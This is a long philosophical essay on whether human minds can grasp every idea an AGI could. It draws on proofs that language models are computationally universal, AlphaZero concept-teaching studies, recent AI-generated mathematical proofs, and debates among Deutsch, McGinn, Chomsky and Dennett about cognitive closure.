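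But a universal machine in Turing's sense simulates other machines without changing its own rules. An ape that could run a human mind only after changes to its neurons would meet a much weaker condition. Almost any large enough collection of neurons would meet that weaker condition if it could be rebuilt.

An ape could also be universal in the full sense, without any surgery, if someone trained it to follow Rogozhin's 22 rules by moving coloured tiles along a row. With enough tiles and rewards, the ape could emulate any computer, including one that was simulating a physicist, but it still wouldn't understand quantum mechanics.

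### Language models and their memory

Language models are real examples of this. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and it writes by adding one prediction after another. Most are transformers, which process each token using weighted averages of information from the tokens before it. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and the model stores numbers with a fixed precision, or number of digits.

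In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans pointed out that a model with these limits is only a finite machine. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read from and write to. With a suitable set of prompts and no change to the model, the combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. For full universality, the memory must be able to grow without limit.

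Other proofs put the memory inside the transformer. The basic one, which Jorge Pérez and colleagues published in 2021, assumes numbers of unlimited precision and a window that grows as the computation runs. Later proofs need much less precision. Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) needs only a fixed amount, as long as the window is big enough to hold all the memory the computation uses. In a construction from Brosamle and Eckstein's *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which in base 2 is about 4 for a million steps and about 6 for a billion billion.

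Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most such proofs use a bigger or more precise model for each longer problem. A universal machine has to be a single machine that handles inputs of any length. They therefore consider one model with a fixed window and fixed precision, and ask what happens to text that doesn't fit in the window. The answer largely determines what the whole system can compute:

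| What the system does with long texts | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| Reads from the front of a string and adds one token at a time to the end | The same as a machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input |
| Does the same but can add two tokens at a time | Everything a Turing machine can |
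| Reads and writes an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

The system that summarizes can't reliably tell whether two long strings are identical, because some different strings will have the same summary. People have the same trouble when they hear two very long numbers and can't write them down. But a system that lets the model run Python programs is universal whatever the model is like. This is the pencil-and-paper objection again, now with a proof that the same model can be part of a universal system or not, depending on the tools it is given.

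### Universality without training

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and colleagues had already replaced the separate memory with the model's own output, which serves as the tape. The follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, tests this on Llama 4, a publicly available model. At each step, the model reads two symbols from the front of a string and adds one or two to the end, then the window moves along by one symbol. A set of 1,857 rules using 249 symbols is enough to make this procedure universal. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols, which allows the string to grow, and the rest add one.

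Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans found a prompt that made Llama 4 follow all the rules correctly, with the randomness in its output switched off. Since each step uses exactly one rule, checking 1,857 cases was enough to establish universality. They assume the string can grow without limit, but the model never needs a bigger context window or more precision.

They then did the same with untrained networks whose weights were random. Such a network produces gibberish, so they searched for a code that translates the 249 symbols into inputs the network happens to handle correctly. Above a certain size, networks of several different designs followed all 1,857 rules. Aaronson's question about the waterfall applies here, since the translation might be doing the computation. The code represents symbols one at a time, so encoding them can't by itself apply a rule that depends on two of them. But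 they chose the code by searching for one that made the network follow the rules, so the search explains part of the result.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) appears to contradict these results. It proves that no single transformer with fixed precision is universal, even if it can write out its intermediate steps. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. In a long enough sum, the numbers that mark each token's position start to repeat, and the weights on individual tokens round to zero, so the model eventually can't tell how many 1s there are. Llama 4 avoided this problem because it only ever had to process its prompt and two symbols.

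Qiao and colleagues also prove that a transformer becomes part of a universal system when it works in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. They tested such a loop on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations. Models either answered the whole problem at once or chose and calculated one operation at a time, with a tool writing each result back into memory. On the longest problems, the loop raised the accuracy of three models by 18, 23 and 35 percentage points. It sometimes did worse on short problems because it took more steps, and a mistake in any of them made the answer wrong, as with the clerk.

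The untrained networks are the best evidence that universality has little to do with thinking. Given the same unlimited string, a random network that can't produce a sentence has exactly the same computational range as Llama 4, which can discuss quantum mechanics. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* concludes that training makes a model easier to program but adds nothing to what it can compute.

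Premise 4 is true of anyone with a pencil and enough paper, so human hardware could run any program an AGI could, given enough time and memory. But the premise is equally true of Rule 110, or of a random network with a long enough string. Universal hardware therefore can't by itself separate thinkers from non-thinkers. The difference must lie in the programs they run or, if the critics of computationalism are right, in something other than computation.

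## Carrying out a computation and understanding it

A person can carry out every step of a program without finding out what the program is about. This counts against premise 5, according to which a mind that can run a computation can thereby understand what it expresses. If the premise is true, universal hardware is enough to let humans understand any idea an AGI has.

### A trillion steps by hand

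Nobody knows what an AGI's program would look like, so a large language model can stand in for one. Assume that it needs 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token. That is about right for a network that uses 500 billion weights per token, with one multiplication and one addition for each. Assume also that a person does one operation every ten seconds, never rests and never makes a mistake. One token then takes 10¹³ seconds. A year has about 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, so the person needs

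10¹³ ÷ (3.156 × 10⁷) ≈ 317,000 years

for a single word fragment, and over six million years for a sentence of twenty.

After the first 317,000 years, the person has a number, perhaps 48,213, which marks a row in a table of tokens. If the row contains part of a Hungarian word and the person can't read Hungarian, they still don't know what the text says. Carrying out the trillion steps didn't help them understand it, because in each step they only multiplied or added two numbers. They might not even realize the work had anything to do with language, since weather forecasting uses the same kind of arithmetic.

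Someone working a trillion times faster would finish a token in ten seconds and still know just as little about it. Many of the operations don't depend on each other, so a million people could also share the work, finishing in about four months if each did a million operations. It would be odd to say that all of them had understood the text, and there is no reason to single out any one of them.

### The machine and the program on top of it

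If computationalism is true, there is a thought somewhere in this arithmetic. We can see where by returning to Turing's universal machine running the adding machine. Two machines are at work, though the adding machine exists only as letters on the universal machine's tape. When the adding machine is in state q₂, it is carrying a 1, but the universal machine is not. It might be halfway through comparing two names, and q₂ is just the string DAA on its tape.

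An old games console emulated on a laptop is separate from the laptop in the same way. The emulated console can crash while the laptop works normally, even though the laptop's processor carries out every instruction for both.

A person working through an AGI's program is the lower machine. If running the right program is enough for having a thought, then the thought belongs to the upper machine, which exists as marks on the person's paper. The systems reply to the Chinese Room uses the same reasoning, which protects premise 3 but undermines premise 5. Someone who uses this reply can't also claim that a person understands an AGI's thoughts by running its program. Memorizing the program wouldn't change this, because it only moves the tape into the person's head.

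So emulation shows that an AGI's thought could occur on human hardware. It doesn't show that the human would be the one having it.

### Explanations instead of steps

Deutsch can accept all of this, because his claim that people are universal explainers concerns explanations and not blind rule-following.

An explanation often lets you skip the computation. Given a number of a million 1s, the adding machine takes 2,000,002 steps to add one, but anyone who understands carrying can see straight away that the answer is a 1 followed by a million 0s. So running a computation is not enough to understand it, and is not always necessary.

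On Deutsch's reading, premise 5 means that if a computation expresses an explanation, people can find out what the explanation is. Running the program might help, as an experiment does. Someone with 317,000 years might change an input, see how the output changes, and guess what a group of weights is for. But the understanding would then come from guessing and testing, and Turing's proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever guess right.

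Another reply is that we have drawn the boundary of the person too narrowly. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools can be part of a thinker. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because he uses the notebook as Inga uses her memory. If paper can hold Otto's beliefs, perhaps the person doing the arithmetic also has the AGI's thoughts on paper.

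But Clark and Chalmers set conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, looks things up easily and trusts what he finds. He also knows what a museum is, so the address connects with everything else he believes and wants. The person doing the arithmetic learns from the sheets only which two numbers to multiply next. The ideas encoded there could become part of the person's mind only if the person could use them when thinking about something else, and it is hard to see how they could do that without already understanding them. The extended mind makes it easier to count paper as human memory, but it doesn't show that the literal version of premise 5 is true.

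### What understanding adds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, which links understanding to compression. We understand a series of observations, on this account, if we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, the equation for an idealized pendulum, together with its starting position, replaces an endless table of the pendulum's position at each moment. Purely random data can't be understood on this account because it has no regularities.

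Compression alone isn't enough. A zip file, they point out, is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. The person also has to be able to use the short version, both to apply it to new cases and to reconstruct what they have forgotten.

Pappus's proof is easy to use in both ways. Someone who remembers only its central idea, reading the same triangle in two directions, can work out the rest and see that a triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles. They would also notice if a line of the proof were wrong. The person with the trillion sums can't do any of this. If they lose a sheet, they have to recalculate it from earlier ones, and they can't tell by looking at a digit whether it is wrong.

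People who study neural networks are in a similar position. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries the algorithm out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers know essentially everything about a neural network at the lowest level, including the value of every weight, and can rerun it as often as they like, but typically don't know how it does what it does.

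### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism could replace premise 5. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

The same-range claim needs the strong form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of the variation in a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. By that measure, people could understand 99 per cent of what a network does and still miss its one alien concept if the network rarely uses it.

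Even the strong form covers only what is "important", which depends on what people want the explanation for. A rough account of a network may include everything needed to steer it but lack the much greater precision needed to guarantee that it is safe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, depends on at least the weak form. If most of a network's concepts were beyond people, it isn't clear how the research could proceed. This gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but evidence for it has to come from cases where a machine has found something and people have tried to learn it.

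### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

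They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero plans by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so for a given position they could compare the line it preferred with worse ones. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at move t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same move of a worse line, they required

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

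at every move. In words, the pattern had to be at least as strong throughout the preferred plan. When a plan works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the lists that met the conditions, they chose one that kept the total size of the numbers as small as possible, which tends to make most of them zero.

Next they tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version did better on new ones. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also required that a concept be easier to rebuild from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

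Each grandmaster then tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Afterwards they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
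| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. (Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply one of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it looks.)

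In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour works because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the detour, the same sacrifice loses. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two surprised the grandmaster, who called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations.

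This is encouraging for Explanatory Optimism, but the study is small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first round might simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A more important limitation is that the study kept only teachable concepts, so it can't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, though many of the discarded ones were probably familiar or useful in only one position.

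It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. They could apply the concepts to new positions, but nobody has managed to summarise the concepts in words. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a player who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. It also reports that players often mentioned the right move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another, perhaps out of habit.

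### The four-colour theorem

In mathematics, the worry that people might have to accept a result they can't follow goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have to be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that, whichever arrangement it contains, one can shrink the map to a smaller one that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the map was already the smallest, so no map needs five. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the shrinking step.

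The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and see for themselves that it works. Nobody could do that with the proof of the four-color theorem, so he argued that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a computer. He compared this to a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he only announces that he has verified a result and that the proof is too long to include. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a method of proof.

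Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. Later work has supported him on reliability. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole argument verified by a general-purpose proof checker, so trusting the proof no longer depends on a program written for this one theorem.

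Tymoczko's objection is stronger as a point about understanding. Mathematicians understand the strategy well enough to explain it in a paragraph, but they can't say why all the cases work out, except that each one does. This doesn't yet count against the same-range claim, because the computer's check didn't provide a deeper reason either. Unless a shorter proof exists, there may be nothing more to understand, and an AGI would also have to go through the cases.

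### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result used an average of about three hours' worth of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts problems instead, and reports formal code for 127 of the 372, or 34 per cent.

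Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

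Understanding the proofs has taken longer. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Bad writing isn't the same as an alien concept, and an editor might be able to fix it. But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems. For the others, readers have a proof but no account of how the model found it.

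One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above ⅞. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check and that a follow-up paper already builds on the result. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which suggests that at least its ingredients are familiar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people also edited the paper for readability.

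### Proofs that nobody has fully understood

Larger proofs followed within weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. This seems to include Alpöge. He steered the project towards a promising approach, but said that Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

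Physicists had already accepted another proof in much the same way. It shows that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that the Lean code stated the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

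When a proof is formally checked, the version people read can differ from the one the computer verified. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the code don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone could fully understand the paper without knowing the argument the computer checked.

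People can also use a result without understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of the October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, had removed technical complications from his work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026, reporting from the Financial Times). This resembles Tymoczko's story about Simon, except that a computer has at least checked the results that were formalized.

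None of this shows that the proofs are beyond human understanding. Experts took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, and the new proofs are only weeks or months old. Alpöge hopes to simplify and explain his. The machines also seem to be building on human ideas. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, that proof needed more time and more people, not a concept that only a machine could have. But people may not be able to grasp a whole proof even if they know the ideas in it. Even AlphaZero's most surprising plans used ideas that chess players already knew.

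Long before AI could write proofs, mathematicians were also relying on some that no single person understood. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, took mathematicians many years and tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human had fully understood the proof when the startup Axiom Math formalized it in November 2026, and that the company says it found 96 minor errors along the way. The specialists who wrote the proof each understood their own part. So far people have held all of it only as a community, but an AGI with enough memory might hold it in one mind.

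## Whether there are ideas no human could grasp

An idea that no human could ever grasp, however long they studied and whatever tools they used, would be a problem for the claim that human and artificial minds can think the same thoughts. A proof that nobody understands today is a much smaller problem, because it may become clear after a few years of study. Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, because people are universal explainers.

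### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks that universality arrives in a jump and not by degrees. One of his examples is number systems. The largest Roman numeral, M, stands for a thousand, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms unless someone invents a new symbol. Each new symbol extends the system only a little. In the decimal system, ten symbols are enough to write any whole number because a digit's value depends on its position.

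He believes that human thought made a similar jump. He allows that there might be intermediate levels of universality, and separate levels for attributes such as consciousness. But in people these attributes all seem to have arrived together, and he knows of no plausible argument that a mind could have one without the others, so he tentatively assumes that it couldn't. He also expects AGI to come in a jump from something much less powerful, so a chatbot that gets better at imitating people isn't necessarily getting closer to AGI.

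This gives Deutsch an answer to Rees, who compares our position with that of a chimpanzee faced with quantum theory. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may be limited in the way an adding machine is, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer. No machine surpasses a universal computer in the way that a universal computer surpasses an adding machine. If thinking works the same way, no mind could surpass ours in the way that ours surpass those of chimpanzees.

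But a universal system is universal only for a particular domain. Decimal numerals can express every whole number, yet no finite string of digits after a decimal point exactly equals one third. Someone who had only ever counted sheep might think the system could express every number. Human thought may likewise have become universal for a very wide domain that still leaves out some explanations.

### The appeal to the supernatural

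Deutsch has a separate argument that nothing is left out. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that another intelligence can understand some aspect of reality and people can't.
2. People must lack either speed and memory or something else.
3. If they lack speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
4. If they lack something else, no machine can make up for it, and this aspect of reality will always be inexplicable to them.
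5. To say so is to say that the world is not explicable.
6. That is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

Deutsch compares belief in a realm that only superhumans could explain to the Greek myth of Persephone, whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter. He thinks accepting such a realm is no better than believing in the gods.

The weak point is step 5, which goes from "inexplicable to us" to "inexplicable". Electrons have an explanation even though chimpanzees can't understand it. The philosopher Colin McGinn made this point in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), when he introduced the term "cognitive closure". Closure is a fact about the mind, and it doesn't make whatever lies beyond that mind's grasp any less real or natural, just as ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it.

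Deutsch could reply that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so their failures aren't evidence about what explainers can do. That is reasonable, but step 5 then holds only for minds that can explain everything that can be explained. The argument was meant to establish that people have such minds, so it is circular as a proof.

Fodor believed that human minds are bounded, but he gave some support to step 5. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his London Review of Books review of McGinn's book on consciousness, he argued that our only substantive notion of explanation is explanation for us. He asked what the difference would be between consciousness having no explanation and having one "that only God can understand".

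If an AGI understood something that no human could, we could tell. Suppose it had a theory of some material that no human could follow. It could still use the theory to predict how the material would behave and to design devices, and we could check whether the predictions came true and the devices worked. A long run of successes would be good evidence that an explanation existed and that we didn't have it, and accepting this wouldn't require belief in anything supernatural.

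Deutsch's argument works better as advice about method. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory. He argues that every claim to the contrary is a bad explanation, since anyone can declare a problem insoluble, just as anyone can declare that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Showing that something is impossible requires explaining why, as mathematicians do when they prove that a proposition is undecidable. He added that even an undecidable function in the laws of physics wouldn't put those laws beyond us. Physicists would call it f(x) and study its properties, though they couldn't always calculate its value.

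This is a good reason not to give up on any particular problem. It is a weaker objection to Rees, who only said that some aspects of reality might be beyond us and didn't claim to know which. Deutsch's demand also applies to his own view. He has no detailed theory of how people create explanations, so he can't show why that process would produce every explanation.

### Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn on bounded minds

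Fodor's main argument for limits, as Vlerick (2014) presents it in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, starts from the structure of the mind. Bricks have no beliefs because they lack the structure for having them. Any theory of the mind must therefore give it some built-in structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could avoid restricting what the mind can believe. Some true and important beliefs would then be unavailable to us. The same reasoning would apply to every other mind, including an AGI's.

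But a fixed structure needn't restrict a system in this way, since a universal machine can carry out any computation even though its rules never change. To refute the same-range claim, Fodor would need to show that human structure excludes something an AGI's structure allows, not merely that humans have a structure.

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the questions that puzzle people into problems, which they can solve in principle, and mysteries, which they can't. Heredity, for example, was a problem that biologists solved. He bases this division on a comparison with language. Children learn to speak from surprisingly little evidence, he argues, because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar and not others. He suggests that people may also have a "science-forming faculty" that leads them quickly to some theories and blocks others. On this view, the expectations that limit what people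 can learn also make learning possible, since a child who expected nothing would have far too many grammars to choose from.

The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because the mind as a whole can grasp things that one of its faculties can't. Vlerick points out that if a language doesn't fit our inborn grammar, this only means that we couldn't pick it up as young children do. Chomsky's colleague Andrea Moro has tested languages that are impossible for the brain in this sense, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*. But researchers who design such a language have to understand its rules.

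Unlike Fodor and Chomsky, McGinn names a specific mystery, which is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure some natural property of the brain explains it, but thinks people can't form the concept of that property. He asks us to imagine a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds did. It might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so physics would always baffle it.

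McGinn thinks we are in a similar position with consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a theory of how brains produce experience should explain the experience of bats, which find their way by echo, so anyone who understood the theory would know what being a bat is like. But he thinks people can't form a concept of the bat's experience, just as someone born blind can't form the concept of seeing red. It's doubtful that a theory has to tell us what an experience is like, since a doctor can understand why an injury hurts without ever having had one like it.

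He later gave a more general reason, which Vlerick also discusses. People understand things by finding basic parts and the laws by which they combine, as physics does with particles and geometry with lines and planes. McGinn thinks that consciousness can't be understood in this way. (His views may have developed since. Kuhn, in *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, presents an account of his early views, followed by McGinn's response and an update.)

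If this is right, it may limit AGIs as much as people. A program consists of simple elements that combine according to rules. If no such combination could capture how consciousness arises, it is hard to see how a program could contain a theory of it. McGinn's defenders could reply that a mind's concepts needn't have the same form as the program that produces it. But they would still have to explain why a program could avoid the limit when a brain, also made of simple parts, can't.

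### Replies to the pessimists

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) accepted that some things might always defy human understanding, but thought that McGinn had given up on consciousness far too soon. He wrote that the brains we are born with probably couldn't manage even long division without pencil and paper, so their unaided limits are a poor guide to what we can understand. He was also unimpressed by McGinn's example of a monkey that can't grasp the concept of an electron. The monkey can't understand questions about electrons either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas people do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. Young children often understand a question but not its answer, but they grow out of this.

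Dennett also saw a tension in Chomsky and Fodor's views. Both had said that people can understand infinitely many sentences of their language. Dennett asked why these would not include the sentences that state the answers to our hardest questions. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, still described ordinary language use, and therefore thought, as "innovative without bounds".

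But an infinite set can still leave things out. The set of even numbers, for example, is infinite but doesn't include 7. Likewise, a language can produce endless new sentences without any of them expressing a particular concept. Dennett's argument therefore also depends on the claim that our vocabulary can grow to express whatever we need, as Rule and Piantadosi think it can.

Vlerick accuses the pessimists of confusing a representation with the thing it represents. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space differently. One uses coordinates, and the other divides space into smaller and smaller squares. Neither can use the other's method, but both can pick out the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, an AGI might have ways of representing the world that we could never use, yet be unable to represent anything in the world that we couldn't represent in our own way.

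The analogy shows that this is possible, but it uses two methods chosen to be equally powerful. If the second creature could divide space only ten times, it could not distinguish some points that the first could. The answer also depends on what counts as "the same thought". If it requires representing a thing in the same way, the two creatures have different thoughts even when they pick out the same point.

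*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) separates two kinds of limit. We are representationally closed to something if we could never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed if we could never intuitively grasp such a theory. McGinn's evidence is mostly that consciousness seems bewildering. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, but physicists have a very accurate theory of it.

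Boudry and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. We can label each corner with a list of four digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Two corners share an edge if their lists differ in exactly one place. Each corner therefore has four edges, and since every edge has two ends, there are

16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32

edges in total. This calculation doesn't require anyone to picture a tesseract, and it's doubtful that anyone can picture one as easily as a cube.

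The distinction is a better defense of science than of the same-range claim. Suppose people found the true theory of consciousness and could calculate with it but never grasp it, while an AGI grasped it easily. This would be a success for science, but the AGI would have had a thought that no human could have.

Whether such ideas exist depends a lot on what counts as grasping. Someone who understands the method above can use it in five dimensions, where it gives 32 corners and 80 edges, and can spot a mistake in someone else's count. They understand the tesseract in the sense that they have a short description they can apply to new cases, but they have no mental image of it. If an AGI's advantage consisted only of such images, we would have its explanations but not all of its experiences.

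Boudry and colleagues also think intuitive grasp can improve. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics at first, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. People also build new metaphors on old ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which had seemed strange until Isaac Newton compared an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

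Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and concluding that humans, who had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. If human understanding does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become ever slower and more expensive as we approach it, rather than stop suddenly.

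Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. It's hard to see how anyone could show that, so the fact that nobody has is only weak evidence that there are no permanent mysteries, and Boudry and colleagues don't rule them out. They add that McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure it was beyond us. This is a good objection to calling a particular thing a permanent mystery, but we can sometimes prove that things are out of reach without identifying any of them. For example, any language has only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than that, so most real numbers have no description of their own. AGIs couldn't describe them individually either. Nobody has a similar proof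 about explanations.

### Expressing, finding and grasping

Much of this dispute becomes clearer if we separate a mind's ability to express an idea, to find it unaided, and to grasp it when taught. Universality in Turing's sense guarantees only that a mind can express whatever a string of symbols can.

Take an idea that can be written in 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text. Anyone with a pencil can express it, because they can write down any string of 1,000 zeros and ones. Finding it by blind search means picking it out of

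2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10³⁰¹

equally simple candidates. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been a computer like that, and no two had checked the same candidate, the chance that one of them had found the idea by now would be about 4 in 10¹⁸⁶.

Checking a single candidate may still be easy. Suppose a lock has 1,000 switches and opens for only one setting. Anyone who knows the setting can enter it in about a quarter of an hour, at one switch a second, but nobody will ever find it by trying them all. A faster machine would make almost no difference, because even one a trillion times faster would take about as long to search the settings of this lock as an ordinary machine would take with 960 switches.

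Hints would greatly shorten the search. If the lock clicked whenever a switch was in the right position, 1,000 flips would be enough. Deutsch thinks people make progress in a similar way, by guessing and criticizing their guesses. A good criticism can rule out a whole class of ideas at once. But this only works if people can tell when an idea is partly right.

Success also depends on where a mind starts searching. If a mind's inclinations led it to try a certain million settings first, and the right one was among them, it would succeed within a million attempts. Another mind with the same speed and memory but different inclinations might never succeed. Chomsky's science-forming faculty could be an inclination of this kind, which would make some theories very unlikely to occur to us without making them unthinkable. An AGI with other inclinations might then find many ideas that people never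 would.

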